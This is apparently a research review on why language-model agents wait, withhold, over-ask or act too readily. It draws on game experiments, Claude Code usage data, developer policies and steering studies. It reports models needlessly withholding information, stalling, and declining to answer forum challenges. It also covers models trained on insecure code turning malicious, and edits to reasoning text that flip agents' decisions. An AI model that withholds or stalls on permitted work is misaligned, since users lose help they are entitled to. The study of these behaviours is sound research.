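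According to Yadav and colleagues, clear steps help models that lack competence, and payment helps models that don't cooperate. o3 fits this description, but GPT-5-mini, which they count as uncooperative, gained more from the steps than from payment. The steps address both problems, because they include an order to send what others request. They add no information about payoffs, and the prompt already included the goal of maximising group revenue. This short instruction still doubled GPT-5-mini's output, which suggests that its withholding was a default that is easy to change. o3's withholding seems harder to change, because the same instruction left its output at less than a third of the maximum. o3 responded strongly to payment, but payment changed the stakes, so that response doesn't show how firmly o3 tends to withhold.

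### Changing the answer every round

In some tasks the best move for most players is to do nothing. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared groups of models with human groups from a 2011 experiment in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*. Between 2 and 17 players each submit a number without seeing anyone else's and try to make the numbers add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much.

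Suppose three players hear that their total is 30 too low. If each of them adds 30, the total ends up 60 too high, and if each then subtracts 60, it is 120 too low. They would succeed at once if each added 10, or if two of them kept their numbers the same and the third added 30. The more players there are, the more useful it is for some of them to repeat their numbers.

People discovered this without communicating. In games that revealed the size of the error, 4% of players in small groups kept the same number for an entire game, as did 12% in medium-sized groups and 19% in large ones. No player in any model group did. People also changed their numbers less often as the group approached the target. Model groups often started with nearly every player changing its number, and at the end their players were still changing numbers far more often than people were.

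This made the models slower than people mainly when players knew the size of the error. In groups of two or three with that information, people needed 4.3 rounds on average, and groups made up of a single model needed between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and the prompt. When players learned only the direction of the error, people needed 9.3 rounds and the models between 6.7 and 9.0. People also improved over successive games, while most of the models did not.

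Overcorrection is part of the reason. On average, human groups moved their total by about 77% of the error and model groups by about 139%. If the error is 30, a group that corrects 77% of it is still about 7 short after one round. A group that corrects 139% overshoots by about 12, and then by about 5 in the other direction. Both would eventually reach the target, so average overcorrection slows a group down but can't alone explain why some model groups used all 15 rounds. Corrections in individual rounds must often have been much further off than the average.

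Maini and colleagues call the constant changing an action bias. The test with the injured deer reverses what action leads to, but their game does not, so it can't show a preference for intervening whatever the outcome. Constant changing can also make sense for copies of one model. Given the same information, they often submit similar or identical numbers, so if one kept its number, the rest might too, and the total would never change. But groups that mixed three different models behaved more diversely and still did no better, so similarity is at most part of the explanation.

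A prompt did not fix the problem. Maini and colleagues advised the models to develop consistent roles and to adapt how strongly they reacted to the group's behaviour, and also showed them the group's total. In small groups that knew the size of the error, the number of rounds needed then rose from 8.5 to 10.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 7.2 to 10.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but fell from 11.3 to 10.0 for Llama 3.3. However, the advice is vague and doesn't tell any particular player to keep its number unchanged. Telling half of the players to change their numbers only in even rounds would test more directly whether a prompt can make these models hold their numbers steady. The models are also older, and the results for large groups come from only a few sessions.

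### Following the marked option

A default is an option that takes effect unless someone chooses otherwise, so a passive agent should be easy to steer with one. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, tested this with a game in which the player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are listed in a table of hidden cells, and the player loses 2 points for each cell uncovered. Some rounds began with the offer of a default basket, which the player could accept or decline. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, so it was often a good choice but not always the best one.

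People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was unmarked and 88% when it was the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the default every time, and GPT-5 Mini took it 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people.

Taking the default was seldom a mistake, however. Without a default, GPT-4o mini averaged 143 points, less than the 150 that random choice would earn, because it used up points uncovering far too many cells. With a default, nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 points, compared with 175 for people. Accepting the default is therefore a good choice for a model that searches this badly. The models accepted uncritically, but they were not too passive by the game's scoring. Accepting was not really inaction either, since the model had to call a function whether it accepted or declined.

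Suggestions are a better way to tell compliance from good judgement, because the game picked the suggested basket at random. People took a suggestion 35% of the time when it came before they had chosen, and most of the older models took it more often. When the suggestion came after a first choice, people switched to it 25% of the time. o3-mini followed early suggestions too readily, more often than people did, but switched to late ones only 7% of the time. Some of that drop is reasonable, because the model may already have checked the basket it chose first, but the drop was much smaller in people.

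Prompting did not reliably bring the models closer to human behaviour. Cherep and colleagues tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and showing the models 12 games that people had played. The human games did change one model's behaviour a lot. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default at the start of a round unless it had seen those games. Built-in reasoning had a clearer effect. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting, but less often than people did at medium effort, which cost roughly 100 times as much.

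In an online shop, an agent can keep the default by doing nothing. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents buy groceries in a simulated shop with two products in each of six categories. They used six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one version, the shop had already selected a product, which stayed selected unless the agent changed it. The researchers varied which product this was, so agents that ignored the preselection would have ended up with it half the time. Agents kept it about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning effort. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning removed the effect, lowering the rate from 84% to 48%.

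Reluctance to act is a poor explanation for the 92%, because agents followed a cue that required action at least as readily as one that required none. In another version of the shop, nothing was preselected, and a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Agents had to select that product themselves to follow the label, and they did so 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. They seem to take any mark on the screen as guidance. That may even be reasonable, since the user had asked for the agent's preferred products and gave no other criteria. Halimeh and colleagues varied the reasoning setting but not the prompt. A request for lactose-free milk, for example, would have shown whether agents keep a preselected product when it is wrong.

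### The same model in different formats

The same model can stall in one format and act too readily in another, whereas if it had one general leaning toward waiting, its errors should mostly go the same way. In Wu and colleagues' test with stated penalties, DeepSeek-R1 answered science questions so readily that it would have scored better by refusing them all, but in the game with free information it answered only 52% of the other agents' requests. o3 was the strongest player in the Diplomacy comparison and took defaults about as often as people did, but in the free-information game it handed in only 45% of the tasks for which it already had every piece. These results come from separate experiments with different prompts and settings, so comparing them can't show exactly what causes the change.

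The format itself is a likely cause. The number game requires every player to enter a number in every round, and models change theirs. In the game with free information, an agent withholds information by writing nothing. A prompt that warns against waiting might have got o3 to send more, but it would probably make the number game worse, because players there already change their numbers too often. The number game could also be used to test the influence of format. In one version, each player's last number would stand unless the player changed it. In the other, every player would have to enter a number again each round. If models changed their numbers much less often in the first version, the apparent bias toward action came largely from being asked to act.

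## Systems in use: waiting, asking permission and hedging

Records of ordinary use seldom let researchers isolate the effect of one change, as they can in a laboratory, because users, jobs and software all vary together. The records still show that a widely used coding agent often stops to ask questions. In a replay of real forum posts, some models left about half of all challenges unanswered. Developers intend at least part of this waiting, since they build permission checks into their products and publish documents on when a model should pause.

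### How often a coding agent stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. According to the software vendor Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on these tasks and users interrupted in 7.1%.

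The gap between those two figures doesn't measure excessive caution, because good questions widen it too. If Claude asks first, a user who would have corrected it halfway through no longer needs to. The reasons for stopping are more informative. Claude itself classified them, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
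|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
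| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent without a password can't proceed, so the 12% is inability. The 35% is harder to judge. Suppose the wrong approach wastes 20 minutes and waiting for the user's choice takes 3. If Claude's preferred approach is right 90% of the time, going ahead wastes 2 minutes on average, so Claude should not ask. At 70%, going ahead wastes 6 minutes on average, so Claude should ask. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often users chose the approach Claude would have taken anyway, which Anthropic doesn't report. It does caution that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

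Some of the users' reasons are evidence of the opposite error. When a user interrupts to supply missing context, Claude has usually gone ahead where a question might have helped. The 17% isn't evidence of either error, because it combines agents that hang, perhaps stalling like the early bug-fixing agents described above, with agents that do too much.

Anthropic argues from the length of turns that models could work more independently than they do. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users and the product were changing as well as the models. But a turn also ends when the work is done, so a short turn may just mean a small or quickly finished job. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's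 success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is better evidence that the agent could manage with less supervision, although the models, the product and the staff's habits may all have contributed to these changes.

### Waiting that comes from the product

By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* lists running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder as steps that need permission. Users can turn on automatic approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. How often the same model stops to wait can therefore depend on the user's settings.

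Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervise, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been bolder from the start, and may give the agent harder tasks.

Some of the waiting may also come from system prompts that users never see. *Executing Actions with Care*, an unofficial copy of part of Claude Code's system prompt, lets the model edit files and run tests freely but requires it to check with the user before steps that are hard to reverse or that affect shared systems. The reason given begins "The cost of pausing to confirm is low". If the copy is genuine, this is the opposite of a cost-of-inaction prompt, and by the decision rule, a model that relies on it should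 pause more often.

Whether the line about pausing is true depends on where the user is. A user at the keyboard can answer in seconds, but one who has left the agent to work overnight will find a question in the morning instead of a finished job. A fixed line can't be right in both cases, and the agent may have no way of knowing which case it is in.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. A rule to confirm irreversible steps should therefore seldom stop an agent. But such a rule may be part of the reason these steps are rare, because an action isn't counted if the agent asks first and the user says no. The figures rely on Claude's classifications of single actions, and Anthropic can't see whether a person reviewed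 the results later.

A developer could separate some of these influences with an experiment on its own product. It would keep the model and permissions the same, give half the sessions the line about pausing and the other half a neutral line, and compare finished work, damage and time lost to waiting. The published usage data contains no such comparison, so a high rate of questions could come from the model, the prompt, the permission settings or the mix of jobs.

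### What developers ask for

Developers' published policies describe when they want a model to pause. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives some rules "root" authority, meaning that neither users nor the businesses building on the models can override them. When two root rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction". Root rules are mostly prohibitions, so a model that does nothing will usually break neither.

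For longer jobs, the 2025 version requires an agreed scope that states what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. Even if going beyond that scope seems to be in the user's best interest, the agent must ask for a wider one first. This rule will sometimes make an agent too passive by the expected-value standard, which OpenAI accepts in exchange for fewer harmful surprises.

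In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user had already explicitly asked for deletion, so the question causes some delay, but it protects against losing a wanted email. An evaluator who counted only completed requests would mark this reply as a failure to act.

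OpenAI also wants models to avoid asking trivial questions. It warns that people may start approving everything automatically if an agent asks for confirmation too often. Extra caution can then make supervision worse, because people approve even important requests without checking them.

OpenAI also limits what models may do on their own initiative. *Our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. Under the 2025 rules, an assistant may advise a user about a dispute with a peer but must never message the peer on its own, and it must not become a whistleblower. A model that followed these rules would look biased on a test that presented wrongdoing and scored silence as omission bias.

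OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. It says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that some changes loosen restraints on models while others add to them. The rule on controlling side effects moved from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change but relays Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Models should also now check when they expect that a person might not endorse a request on reflection. OpenAI's example is an angry email that its author might later regret sending. The model can raise the concern, but the user decides.

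Anthropic's policy puts more emphasis on what is lost by not acting. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harmful or dishonest behaviour, so in the decision rule *D* is rarely zero. They want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. They also want it to stop whenever Anthropic genuinely tells it to, partly because stopping, which they call the "null action", is rarely harmful. This is compatible with their warning about caution, because obeying an order to stop is different from refusing a user's ordinary request, but a model could still overgeneralise from either position.

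These policies describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always match the constitution, although it says the text plays a crucial role in training. The policies therefore show that developers want models to wait in some situations, but they can't explain why a model paused in any particular case.

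### Leaving challenges on a forum unanswered

*Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) tested how models respond to comments that dispute a forum post, using about 71,000 pairs of posts and comments from Reddit and a discussion site called Moltbook. Models could reply with substance, acknowledge the comment briefly or take no action. Claude was the model most likely to take no action, even though its constitution warns against too much caution. The researchers replayed old discussions, so nobody was waiting for an answer.

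| Model | Declined with no policy in the prompt | Declined when told always to decline | Declined when told always to reply with substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Codex | 12.3% | 100% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 94.2% | 0% |

Claude always replied when the prompt ordered it to, but obedience is enough to explain that. Changing the forum label is more revealing because it doesn't include an instruction. With the same posts, Claude declined to reply to 42.7% of challenges when the prompt placed them in a Moltbook community about AI, and 97.7% when it placed them in r/Showerthoughts, a Reddit forum for passing thoughts. The difference is about 4.0 in log-odds, compared with 1.5 for the strongest Diplomacy prompt. These were the lowest and highest rates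 among ten labels, so a typical difference would be smaller. The label also gives Claude relevant information, since a factual correction may be unwelcome in a forum for idle remarks. Even so, Claude's silence varies too much with the forum's name to reflect a fixed tendency to stay out of arguments.

The software around the model also affected how often it declined. In Anthropic's command-line agent, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 51.3% of challenges that were visible to other people and 20.0% of hidden ones. When the researchers sent requests directly to the model, the figures were 40.5% and 35.4%. All the closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, declined more often when the challenge was visible. The open models did the reverse or showed little or no difference. Keeping the parameters private is a doubtful explanation for this difference, because the closed models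 are probably also much larger than the open ones, which have 7 to 20 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also report that switching model versions can change behaviour without the operator noticing. On r/buildapc, a forum about assembling computers, Claude Opus 4.6 declined 32% of challenges and Opus 4.7 declined 7%. But the first figure has a margin of error of 15 points, and the researchers attribute most of the gap to the surrounding software and system prompt. Their comparison of two OpenAI models is cleaner because both ran without agent software. Across nine communities, GPT-5.5 declined 27.9 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4. The difference was 50.3 points on r/Showerthoughts but 3.3 on r/buildapc, so a test on r/buildapc alone could have missed it.

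Models did not generally fall silent as a discussion went on. Over four turns, Claude kept replying close to 60% of the time, while gpt-oss-20B's reply rate fell from 58% to 41% and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 73% to almost 100%. However, four turns are weak evidence about agents that run for days.

These results do not show that the silence was excessive, because the study did not measure whether a reply would have improved the discussion, and leaving a hostile comment alone is often wise. Llama's habit of answering everything may be the worse policy. Some of Llama's apparent disobedience was a counting error. The researchers checked ten replies that had been counted as substantive when Llama was told to decline, and five were refusals with an explanation.

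### Forecasts that stop short of the evidence

Hedging can lead to inaction at an earlier point, when an agent estimates how likely an event is. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 did good research and then gave a probability that seemed to contradict it. The tests with stated penalties mostly found models too ready to answer, so these cases would be an exception.

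| Question, for late 2025 | Agent's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will New York's mayoral election draw more than 1.3 million ballots? | 25% | more than 2 million |
| Will the UN Security Council adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto? | 8% | adopted on 17 November |
| Will the US or Venezuela confirm direct contact? | 10% | Trump called Maduro on 21 November |
| Will the Argentine peso lose at least 8%? | 85% | it lost about 5% |

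In the New York case, the agent noted that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many. Multiplying the two gives 1.34 million, just above the threshold. But the agent called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and settled on 25%. FutureSearch thinks the agent backed away from a correct conclusion.

The agent was right about the ratio, though. It turned out to be more than 1.8, so the calculation was far off. The agent's mistake was how it handled the uncertainty. An estimate just above the threshold, with errors equally likely in both directions, supports a forecast slightly above 50%. More uncertainty moves that forecast closer to 50%, but never down to 25%. To go that low, the agent needed a reason to expect a low turnout.

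Three of the four forecasts fit a habit of assuming that nothing much will happen, which FutureSearch compares to an old forecasters' adage, "things don't happen". The peso forecast is the exception and looks overconfident. The agent was 85% sure of a large change that didn't come, and it wrote seven paragraphs about that scenario and one line about the one that occurred.

These cases are weak evidence of a habit because human forecasters found them all, including the New York case, while auditing 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Even a perfect forecaster who gives 8% to a hundred events will see about eight of them occur, and those eight will be among its worst scores. Hindsight can also make an agent look more perceptive than it was, since an agent that lists several ways a resolution might pass will seem to have identified the right one once it has passed. A better test would take every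 question to which the agent gave, say, 5 to 15% and check whether many more than a tenth of those events occurred. FutureSearch found the pattern in Opus 4.6 but couldn't rule it out for the agents built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it did not test whether a prompt would change it.

If the habit is real, a prompt about the losses from inaction is a poor remedy, because the error is in the agent's probability estimate. In the running example, success gains 10, failure loses 30 and delay loses 10. An agent that believes its chance of success is 25% expects to lose 20 by acting, so it waits, although it should act if the true chance is above 50%. To get it to act, a prompt would have to make delay seem twice as bad as it is. The agent would then also act when 25% was the right estimate and waiting was better.

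A better test would use a full set of questions and have the agent write down the probability its evidence implies before giving its final forecast. If the final forecasts score worse on average than the earlier probabilities, the agent is discarding good conclusions and could report the earlier number instead. If they score better, its doubts are useful overall, even though they were wrong in New York.

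## Where the passivity comes from: evidence from training and model internals

A prompt changes only a model's input. To find out where a default such as waiting came from, researchers have to compare a model at different stages of training, alter its internal activity, or measure how likely each action is before the model reasons. Most studies of this kind measure related habits, such as avoiding losses or dividing money evenly, rather than passivity itself, so they are better evidence of how a default can arise than of why a particular model waits.

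### Three accounts

People often prefer inaction, and a model trained to predict their writing may imitate that preference. A second possibility is that the model learns in post-training that doing less is safer, because human raters mark down rash or harmful answers. A third possibility is that the model learns from text to write as many kinds of characters, and post-training makes a careful assistant the usual one. A prompt could then bring out a different character.

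| Account | Base model | Rewording the prompt | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | already about as passive as people | matters if the new wording resembles different human examples | passive where people in similar situations are |
| Caution rewarded in post-training | little or no passivity | neutral rewording matters little | passive where acting resembles something raters penalised |
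| A character | as passive as whoever the text depicts | matters if it changes who seems to be speaking | passive wherever that character would be |

These explanations overlap. Rewarding caution might work by making the assistant a more timid character, and the model may have learned timidity from timid people. Still, Cheung and colleagues found omission bias in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in its base model, which is evidence against the explanation that models simply imitate people.

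### Copying people's choices

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human choices. They told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. With a sure payment of 10, in 37.5% of runs the models took it if it was in the currency people preferred but not if it was in the other. With a sure payment of 5, half of what the lottery paid, they still did so in 17.0% of runs.

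Following other people can be sensible, because they may know something about Tenits that the prompt leaves out. So in another version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that they like having more money. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly, and GPT-4o always explained the choice as a liking for Tenits.

A further experiment comes closer to measuring passivity than a preference for one currency does. The models could accept a coin toss that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7, or reject it and get nothing. Rejecting the bet leaves the default in place, and it is excessively passive when the possible loss is below $6, because the bet then gains money on average. Before choosing, the models read invented results about people who were either loss averse or gain-seeking. Most of the gain-seeking people accepted even a bet with equal wins and losses. The table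 shows how heavily the models then weighed losses relative to gains.

| What the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| People are loss averse | 1.22–1.26 | 1.74 |
| People are gain-seeking | 1.07 | 0.93–0.94 |

The ranges cover two versions of the text, one describing 43 people and the other 10,583. The number of people made no significant difference, though 43 people are much weaker evidence than 10,583.

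Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts of real papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after an abstract reporting that people weigh them almost twice as heavily, and 1.04 times as heavily after one reporting almost no loss aversion. At a weight of 1.79, it turns down a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $4, which gains $1 on average. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, and following it may explain much of the difference between the two results. The experiment with invented results did not include this instruction.

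These experiments show that models copy a human bias from text in the prompt, but not that training on human text gave them the bias. GPT-4o's weight was only 1.09 when it read no abstract, although its training text presumably included a great deal about loss aversion, which is mild evidence against the imitation account. The copying was also easy to reduce. When GPT-4o answered for all the bets at once, the invented results changed its choices only where the possible win and loss were equal, so copying did not lower its expected winnings.

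### Post-training may reward haste too

Raters might reward caution or, just as plausibly, quick answers. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suspect that training models to satisfy users makes the models impatient, because users like direct answers without many follow-up questions. They tested patience with a simulated job search. Each day the agent gets unemployment pay and a job offer, and it can either take the offered wage permanently or wait for another offer. Because waiting is one of the two options, the test measures passivity directly.

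The researchers used each model's choices to estimate its discount factor, which is how much it values a dollar tomorrow relative to a dollar today. Suppose unemployment pays $100 a day, and each day's job offer is equally likely to be $150 or $250 a day. An agent offered $150 should wait for $250 if its discount factor is above 0.5 and accept if it is below. At 0.9, waiting for $250 is worth about $2,230 in today's money, and accepting is worth only $1,500. At 0.3, waiting is worth about $181 and accepting about $214.

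Average discount factors across the models and versions of the task mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8, well below usual estimates for people. In the job-search prompt, the agent's goal was to maximise its lifetime income, and it faced a daily chance of dying. The estimates already account for that risk, so the agent had no other reason to discount later income. The models therefore tended to accept poor offers too soon, which is the opposite of excessive passivity.

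This haste varied, though. For most models, estimates of the discount factor had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 even when the wording stayed the same. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost any offer, and no discount factor fitted its choices. A low estimate could also mean that a model underestimated later offers, not that it gave less weight to later income.

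Cook and colleagues did not compare base models, so their explanation remains a suspicion, as does Payne's view that human ratings taught GPT-5.2 restraint. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model on worked solutions, which changed when it escalated decisions. This shows that training can set the threshold for escalating, but not that ordinary post-training set the original one.

Post-training could reward caution in moral advice and speed in everyday tasks, which would fit both the omission bias and the hasty job seekers. But because this explanation could fit either result, it explains little until someone specifies in advance which behaviour raters reward in which tasks. Developers could check this by counting how often raters prefer the more passive of two answers.

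### A cautious character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, give the most detailed version of the character account in *The Persona Selection Model*, and say the idea has been around for years. To predict text well, a base model has to predict what many different people, fictional characters and machines would write next. Post-training then refines one such character, which they call the Assistant. Training the model on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

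The character account explains why models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks also start to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change doesn't appear. The account also explains an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

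Other evidence comes from behaviour that developers are unlikely to have rewarded. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The patterns of internal activity that represent concepts in a base model also mostly keep their meaning after post-training. Researchers have found patterns that are active when a model processes text about sycophantic or secretive people, and adding these patterns to the model's activity makes the assistant sycophantic or secretive.

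Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They leave open whether something other than the Assistant character also drives behaviour, and whether this will change as training changes. They also say it is often hard to tell whether a given behaviour supports the account.

None of these examples concerns waiting, but the account implies that training a model to turn down risky requests should make the Assistant more timid in general, including in board games and simulated shops. The timidity should spread less if the training prompts explicitly ask for caution, just as asking for insecure code stops the malice from spreading. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a base model on the same refusals, one with prompts that ask for caution and one without, and compare how often each orders its units to hold in Diplomacy.

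If a prompt selects a character, describing a different person should change a model's choices. Cook and colleagues tested this with 60 detailed fictional people. The models played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. The choice of person explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each other model tested. In the job search, it explained very little for any model. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant called Kathleen, it still gave away 45% of the money and justified this as an accountant might.

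Stated priorities had much more effect. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) told three models how much weight to give their own payoff, their partner's payoff, equality and the environment. They then estimated the models' priorities from their choices in three games about shared resources. The estimated priorities correlated strongly with the intended ones (0.87 to 0.92), but the match was uneven. When models were told to prioritize only the environment, its estimated share of the weight was 0.99 in one game but 0.42 in another.

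Giving the model a name, an age and a job therefore has much less effect than telling it what to value. This looks more like following an instruction than becoming someone else. The character account fits this result if the Assistant plays Kathleen as an actor would and keeps its own preferences, but then the account no longer predicts that a new role in the prompt will change how passive a model is.

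### Changing a model's internal activity

A control vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Cook and colleagues built theirs from pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words. One prompt might describe "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "a fair and equitable agent". Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's gives a direction, and adding a multiple of it pushes the model toward selfishness or fairness without changing the prompt.

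The researchers first showed how much the prompt could change the models' offers. In the dictator game, most models offered close to half of the money. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% when it played the first player, but only about 1% when it advised that player. When the researchers disguised the game as a currency trade, offers moved toward zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. These shifts toward zero are not purely effects of wording, because the currency version has no obvious person to treat unfairly.

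Control vectors also moved offers, toward zero in one direction and toward an even split in the other. Gemma 3, which normally gave nothing, began to share at extreme settings. This may still be a form of obedience. The prompt contained no instruction to be fair, but the vector comes from an instruction, and adding it may reproduce inside the model much of what that instruction would have done.

In the job search, a vector for risk tolerance could set Phi 4's discount factor almost anywhere up to about 0.85, so its readiness to accept an offer was easy to change. Gemma 3's discount factor did not respond at any strength. Cook and colleagues suspect that the task makes good vectors hard to build, or that models represent some preferences too diffusely for a single direction to capture. The vector's failure, like that of a weak prompt, therefore doesn't show whether Gemma's patience is a deep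 disposition.

The CogBias benchmark includes status quo and omission bias as one of four categories in a family of judgement biases. Huang and colleagues asked three models the same questions with and without a detail that might bias the answer. They then added an instruction to think carefully and consider only objective facts and expected outcomes, which lowered accuracy across the judgement family by 4.4 points. Their summary of the largest changes covers the five biases that improved most and the five that worsened most. Status quo bias is in neither group, so its change was between a gain of 4.5 points and a loss of 11.6.

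They also built a steering direction for each family and subtracted it from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. This reduced judgement biases by 27.9% on average. Llama's scores on 25 other tests barely fell, but Qwen's fell by 19 points. Huang and colleagues consider judgement biases deeper than habits such as choosing the first option on a list, because the prompt reduced those habits sharply but did little to judgement biases, which only strong steering reduced.

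I doubt this tells us much about passivity. Random directions reduced bias almost as well as the learned ones, which did better by only 1.6%, so much of the benefit may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The direction for judgement biases came from prompts about whether past examples are a good guide to the future, which don't mention defaults or inaction. Huang and colleagues caution that their explanation of how training produces different biases rests on correlations. Settling the question would require models trained in different ways.

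### How much is decided before reasoning

A model may lean toward an action before it has worked anything out. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small maze to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On each turn, the model could go left, right, up or down. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced an immediate answer and recorded the probability of each move.

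Before any reasoning, the model gave the move it eventually chose an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 by chance. The average was 0.66 when it ended up going right, 0.37 for left, and 0.14 each for up and down. These four figures would add up to 1 if the model started every turn with the same probabilities regardless of the maze, and to 4 if it always gave its eventual choice a probability of 1. They add up to 1.31, so the model started with a strong lean toward certain directions, and its initial probabilities held only a little information about the move it would make.

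This lean is a prior over actions and corresponds to *a* in the formula for waiting, measured before the model has considered the stakes. The maze had no option to wait, so the experiment doesn't test passivity directly. But if waiting were a move with a high prior, a model that answered at once would often wait, and one that reasoned first might not. That would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning reduced omission bias and that prompts asking for a tentative answer up front increased it.

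Reasoning mostly replaced the initial lean. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. By the last quarter, the eventual move had an average probability of 0.92. The lean may still have influenced the decision somewhat, since decisions to go right settled earliest (39% of the way through) and decisions to go down settled latest (61%). Going right may also have been easier to work out, because the maze always had the same layout.

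At least in the model that Okcu and colleagues studied, editing the text of the reasoning changed decisions much more easily than the internal edits they tried. When they inserted a sentence asserting that the second most likely move was correct, the model switched to that move every time if its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Adding a direction to the activations produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no better than adding a random direction.

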